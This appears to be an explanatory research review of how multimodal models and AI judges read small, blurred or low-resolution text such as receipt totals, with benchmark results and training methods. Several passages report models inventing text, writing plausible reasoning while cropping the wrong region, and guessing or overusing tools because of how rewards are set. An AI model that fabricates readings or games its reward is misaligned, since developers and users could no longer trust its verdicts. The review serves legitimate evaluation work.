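In *ReadBench*, Clavié and Brand (2025) tested how well models answer questions about text shown as images. They took existing text benchmarks, rendered the passages or answer options in 12-point Arial on A4 pages, and kept the questions as ordinary text. Before the main test, they varied the resolution from 72 to 300 pixels per inch for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its scores barely changed.

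Their conclusion that lower resolution doesn't hurt reading is too broad. At 72 pixels per inch, 12-point type is 12 pixels high and its capital letters are about 9. That is small but probably still legible, so the experiment may never have lowered the resolution enough to remove the detail needed for reading. A model can also misread a few characters in a passage and still choose the right answer.

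Isolated characters are harder to read at low resolution than passages are. In *Context-Independent OCR with Multimodal LLMs*, the same Gemini model did worse than a dedicated OCR service on low-resolution images of Japanese characters. A receipt total is more like those characters than like a passage, because the surrounding words don't reveal its last digit.

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) rendered questions as images of 1,280 × 720 pixels and then shrank them. On a set of school science questions, most of their seven models kept their accuracy until the images were half the original width and height, but accuracy dropped sharply at smaller sizes. The exception was InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component that adjusts how it processes images of different resolutions.

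For clean print, extra resolution seems to help up to a threshold and do little beyond it. Developers can find their own judge's threshold by shrinking pages with known text until the judge's readings of the totals start to change.

### Text that is too small or blurred

Photographs reach that limit much sooner. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, asked people to film packages, books and other objects while walking backward. The text is readable in the close first frame, so the researchers knew the correct text for the later frames, where it is small and often blurred. GPT-5 transcribed the clear frames, and a human annotator checked and corrected the transcriptions for the test set. The median text height fell from 28 pixels in the first frame to 11 in the last.

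Accuracy on these frames began to decline at a text height of about 20 pixels. On clean, computer-generated eye charts, most of the models still got at least 90% of the characters right at about 5 pixels. At 4 pixels, Kimi K2.6 got 40% right, GPT-6 Astra 27% and GPT-5 11%.

The 14-pixel type on the capped page lies between these two limits. A judge could probably read type that small in a clean scan, but it might well misread it in a photographed receipt. A crop from the original would help if the photo was sharp before resizing, but not if the camera never captured the digit.

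The prompt told the models to return nothing if no text was legible. On frames with text up to 20 pixels high, they rarely did:

- GPT-5 returned nothing on 14.5% of frames, the highest rate of any model.
- GPT-6 Astra returned nothing on 7.4%.
- Kimi K2.6 returned nothing on 6.5%.

Tang and Shin left out Anthropic's models, because they declined to reproduce long copyrighted passages from books in the test set.

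These rates don't show how often a model should have declined. Many frames contain some legible text, and the prompt gave models no way to mark a single line as unreadable. A judge of receipts needs that option, since the store name may be legible when the total is not.

Words that weren't in the reference also made up only 6.3% of GPT-5's output on these frames, compared with 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. Both figures include ordinary misreadings, so they are upper limits on invented text. GPT-5's lower rate fits the idea that a model invents less if it declines more often, but two models are too few to establish that.

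### Reading more of the small print

Tang and Shin also trained two Qwen3-VL models on these videos, first to imitate the transcriptions and then with GRPO. The reward was an F1 score based on how many words matched, regardless of order. On text up to 20 pixels high, the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 rose by 14.2 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by 9.9.

Part of the gain may come from enlargement. The trained models received every image at three times its width and height, up to a one-megapixel cap, while the original models received the images at their original size. Enlarging a blurred word gives the model more tokens for each character, though it adds no detail.

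In a separate analysis, Tang and Shin gave the trained and original models the same enlarged images and measured which areas they attended to. The original models attended mostly to the largest print. On a cereal box, the original 4B model transcribed the brand and product name but skipped the smaller claims below them, some of which the trained model read. At least part of the problem was therefore how the model used the image, not the image itself. A judge with the same tendency could read the store name on a receipt but attend too little to the total.

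Training didn't make the models invent less text. When runaway repetition is excluded, words missing from the reference made up 26.5% of the 4B model's output before training and 26.6% after. For the 8B model, the share rose from 21.4% to 24.7%, although the margins of error overlap. Tang and Shin acknowledge that the training labels may have encouraged guessing. All frames from a video share one transcription, so the reference can include words that a later frame no longer shows.

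All these results come from a single pass over the image. Tang and Shin note that commercial models do substantially better when they can reason with the image step by step, which takes one to seven minutes per image. So some text that looks illegible in one pass is readable, and a judge should probably try cropping the image before it declines.

### When the judge can already read the text

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that legible text isn't enough. They gave models the same school math problems as typed text and as images. In a third version, the model transcribed the image and solved the problem from its own transcription. The table shows the share of problems four of the models solved.

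| Model | Typed text | Image | Transcribe, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B could evidently read the problems, because nearly all of them could be solved from its transcriptions. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy lost on images to shorter reasoning. Across their tests, the model wrote an average of 618 characters per answer for typed text and only 32 for images. After they trained it to reproduce its own typed-text reasoning when given the image, its accuracy on images rose to 92.7%, with the image encoder frozen and the resolution unchanged.

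However, transcribing first is not a safe default, since it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 28 points. Prompt format also had large effects. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the problems when the image contained everything, but only 4.5% when the instruction came separately as text. A drop that large looks more like a problem with its answer format than with its reading.

Overall transcription quality, measured by word error rate, correlated only weakly with accuracy on images (0.238 across models and tasks). Sun and colleagues suggest that errors in a few important symbols, such as a digit on a receipt, matter more than the average error rate.

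Too much text can have a similar effect. In *ReadBench*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was sensitive to the length of the text but not to resolution. On a test of finding and combining simple facts, replacing typed text with images lowered its score by 7.1% for single pages and by 18.8% across all lengths. Giving a judge only the relevant page could therefore help even if every page is legible.

Clavié and Brand also found that different models had trouble with different questions. They counted a mismatch whenever a model was right with typed text and wrong with images, or the reverse. For any two models, only 20% to 35% of the questions with a mismatch in either model had one in both, even when the models came from the same family. This suggests that a different judge might catch errors that remain at a higher resolution. But some mismatches are presumably due to chance, and the comparison doesn't show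 whether two models misread the same word.

A judge can also follow a different procedure at the same resolution. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) had a judge describe what it saw, list the claims in each answer and check them against the image before scoring. On *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, this raised the untrained model's accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 on reasoning. These gains are modest, and neither category is specifically about text. But unlike a sharper image, this procedure addresses the judge that can read 28.88 and still accepts 28.86.

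### A judge with a crop tool

In *ARM-Thinker*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that can use tools before it gives a verdict. It can crop and enlarge an image, retrieve pages from a long document, or check an answer's text, for example by counting its words. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it with GRPO in two stages. The first stage rewarded the model for trying a tool, and the second rewarded correct verdicts, with a bonus if the model had also used a tool successfully.

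In one example, two answers give different zip codes for mailing a complaint form. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose 89104 and described it as clearly visible. ARM-Thinker retrieved the pages most relevant to the question, found 89706 on one of them and chose correctly. Page retrieval is the tool that helped, so finding the right page mattered more here than seeing it at higher resolution.

Ding and colleagues tested both models with and without tools. Of the four benchmarks, only ARMBench-VL measures judging. The other three consist of questions about small details in images that are often very large, so they mostly test whether cropping can recover detail lost in resizing.

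| Benchmark | Original model, no tools | Original model, tools | ARM-Thinker, no tools | ARM-Thinker, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | 46.1% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| V* | 75.4% | 50.3% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.1% | 60.1% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 64.6% | 51.8% | 70.5% | 73.7% |

A crop tool alone can make a judge less accurate. The model that ARM-Thinker was trained from lost accuracy on all four benchmarks when given the tools, including 25 points on V*. ARM-Thinker itself gained 3.2 to 5.4 points from the tools. On ARMBench-VL, training improved the model by 13.1 points even with the tools switched off.

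The 5.4-point gain in judging also covers more than cropping, because a third of the benchmark score comes from tasks that use the text checks. With tools, ARM-Thinker scored 67.6% on fine visual details, 73.8% on following instructions and 52.4% on long documents. The long-document tasks are the closest to reading receipts. They ask for a choice between two answers or a verdict on a single one, so ARM-Thinker did barely better than guessing, which would give about 50%. GPT-4o scored 58.7% on them.

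Another model wrote the benchmark's wrong answers for visual details and documents, and the judge is unlikely to share these planted errors. The benchmark may therefore miss the main benefit of giving the judge a crop, which is that the judge would share fewer of the student's misreadings if resizing had caused them. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to test the judge on totals that a student actually misread.

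### Cropping the wrong line

A crop helps only if it contains the right text. *Walk the Talk* (2026) describes models that write plausible reasoning while making imprecise or irrelevant crops. Rewards based only on the final answer often hide this problem. For example, a judge could enlarge the subtotal instead of the total, read it accurately, and reject a correct total. Developers can check for this error by saving the crops and looking for the disputed figure in them.

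Models can also crop too often. *Act Wisely* (2026) reports that many open-source models use tools whenever they are available, even if they could answer directly. Ding and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added a fixed reward for using a tool. Their model made about 1.15 calls per case and reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 0.7 calls and 77.5% when the reward ignored tools. Their final reward, which depends on whether the tool was useful, gave the highest accuracy of the three with about 1.12 calls.

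*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a reward that compares the student's number of tool calls with a target estimated by experts. A separate reward comes from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which checks whether the student interpreted the tool's output correctly. If the student crops a receipt and reads 28.86, the judge has to read the same crop, and it may repeat the error if the printed 8 looks like a 6 at any size.

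Even when a judge reads the text correctly, its reading may not affect the reward. The verifier in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) chooses its checks for each question. These can include an exact match, a check that allows small deviations in continuous values, and a visual check for content such as charts, tables and documents. If the verifier treats a receipt total as a continuous value, it may accept 28.86 in place of 28.88.

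### Using crops to label the training data

Developers can also use crops before training so that they don't have to crop during training. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) cut small regions out of images, each typically less than a tenth of the total area. Strong models wrote questions about these crops and answered them, and the researchers kept only the questions whose answers largely agreed. The student model then answered from the full image, with a box drawn around the region. Its rewards came from comparing its answers with the strong models' answers from the crops.

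The trained students got better at questions about small details even without the box or a crop, so the full image must have contained detail they hadn't been using. For a receipt, a strong model would read the total from an enlarged line, and the student would learn to find and read the total on the whole page.

Agreement between the strong models doesn't rule out a shared misreading, although a sharp crop should make one less likely. *ZoomGain* (2026) requires each of two models to answer correctly from the crop in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Three models also try to answer without seeing the image, and the method rejects the question if all three succeed at least 3 times. This removes questions that models can answer from a language prior, such as one about a familiar slogan on a sign.

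Labels from crops can also depend on detail that the student can't see. If the student's copy of the page is so small that an 8 and a 6 look identical, a reward for answering 28.88 teaches it to guess. Before using a label like this, developers should check that the digit is still legible at the student's resolution. If it isn't, they can give the student a larger image or train it to report that it can't read the total.
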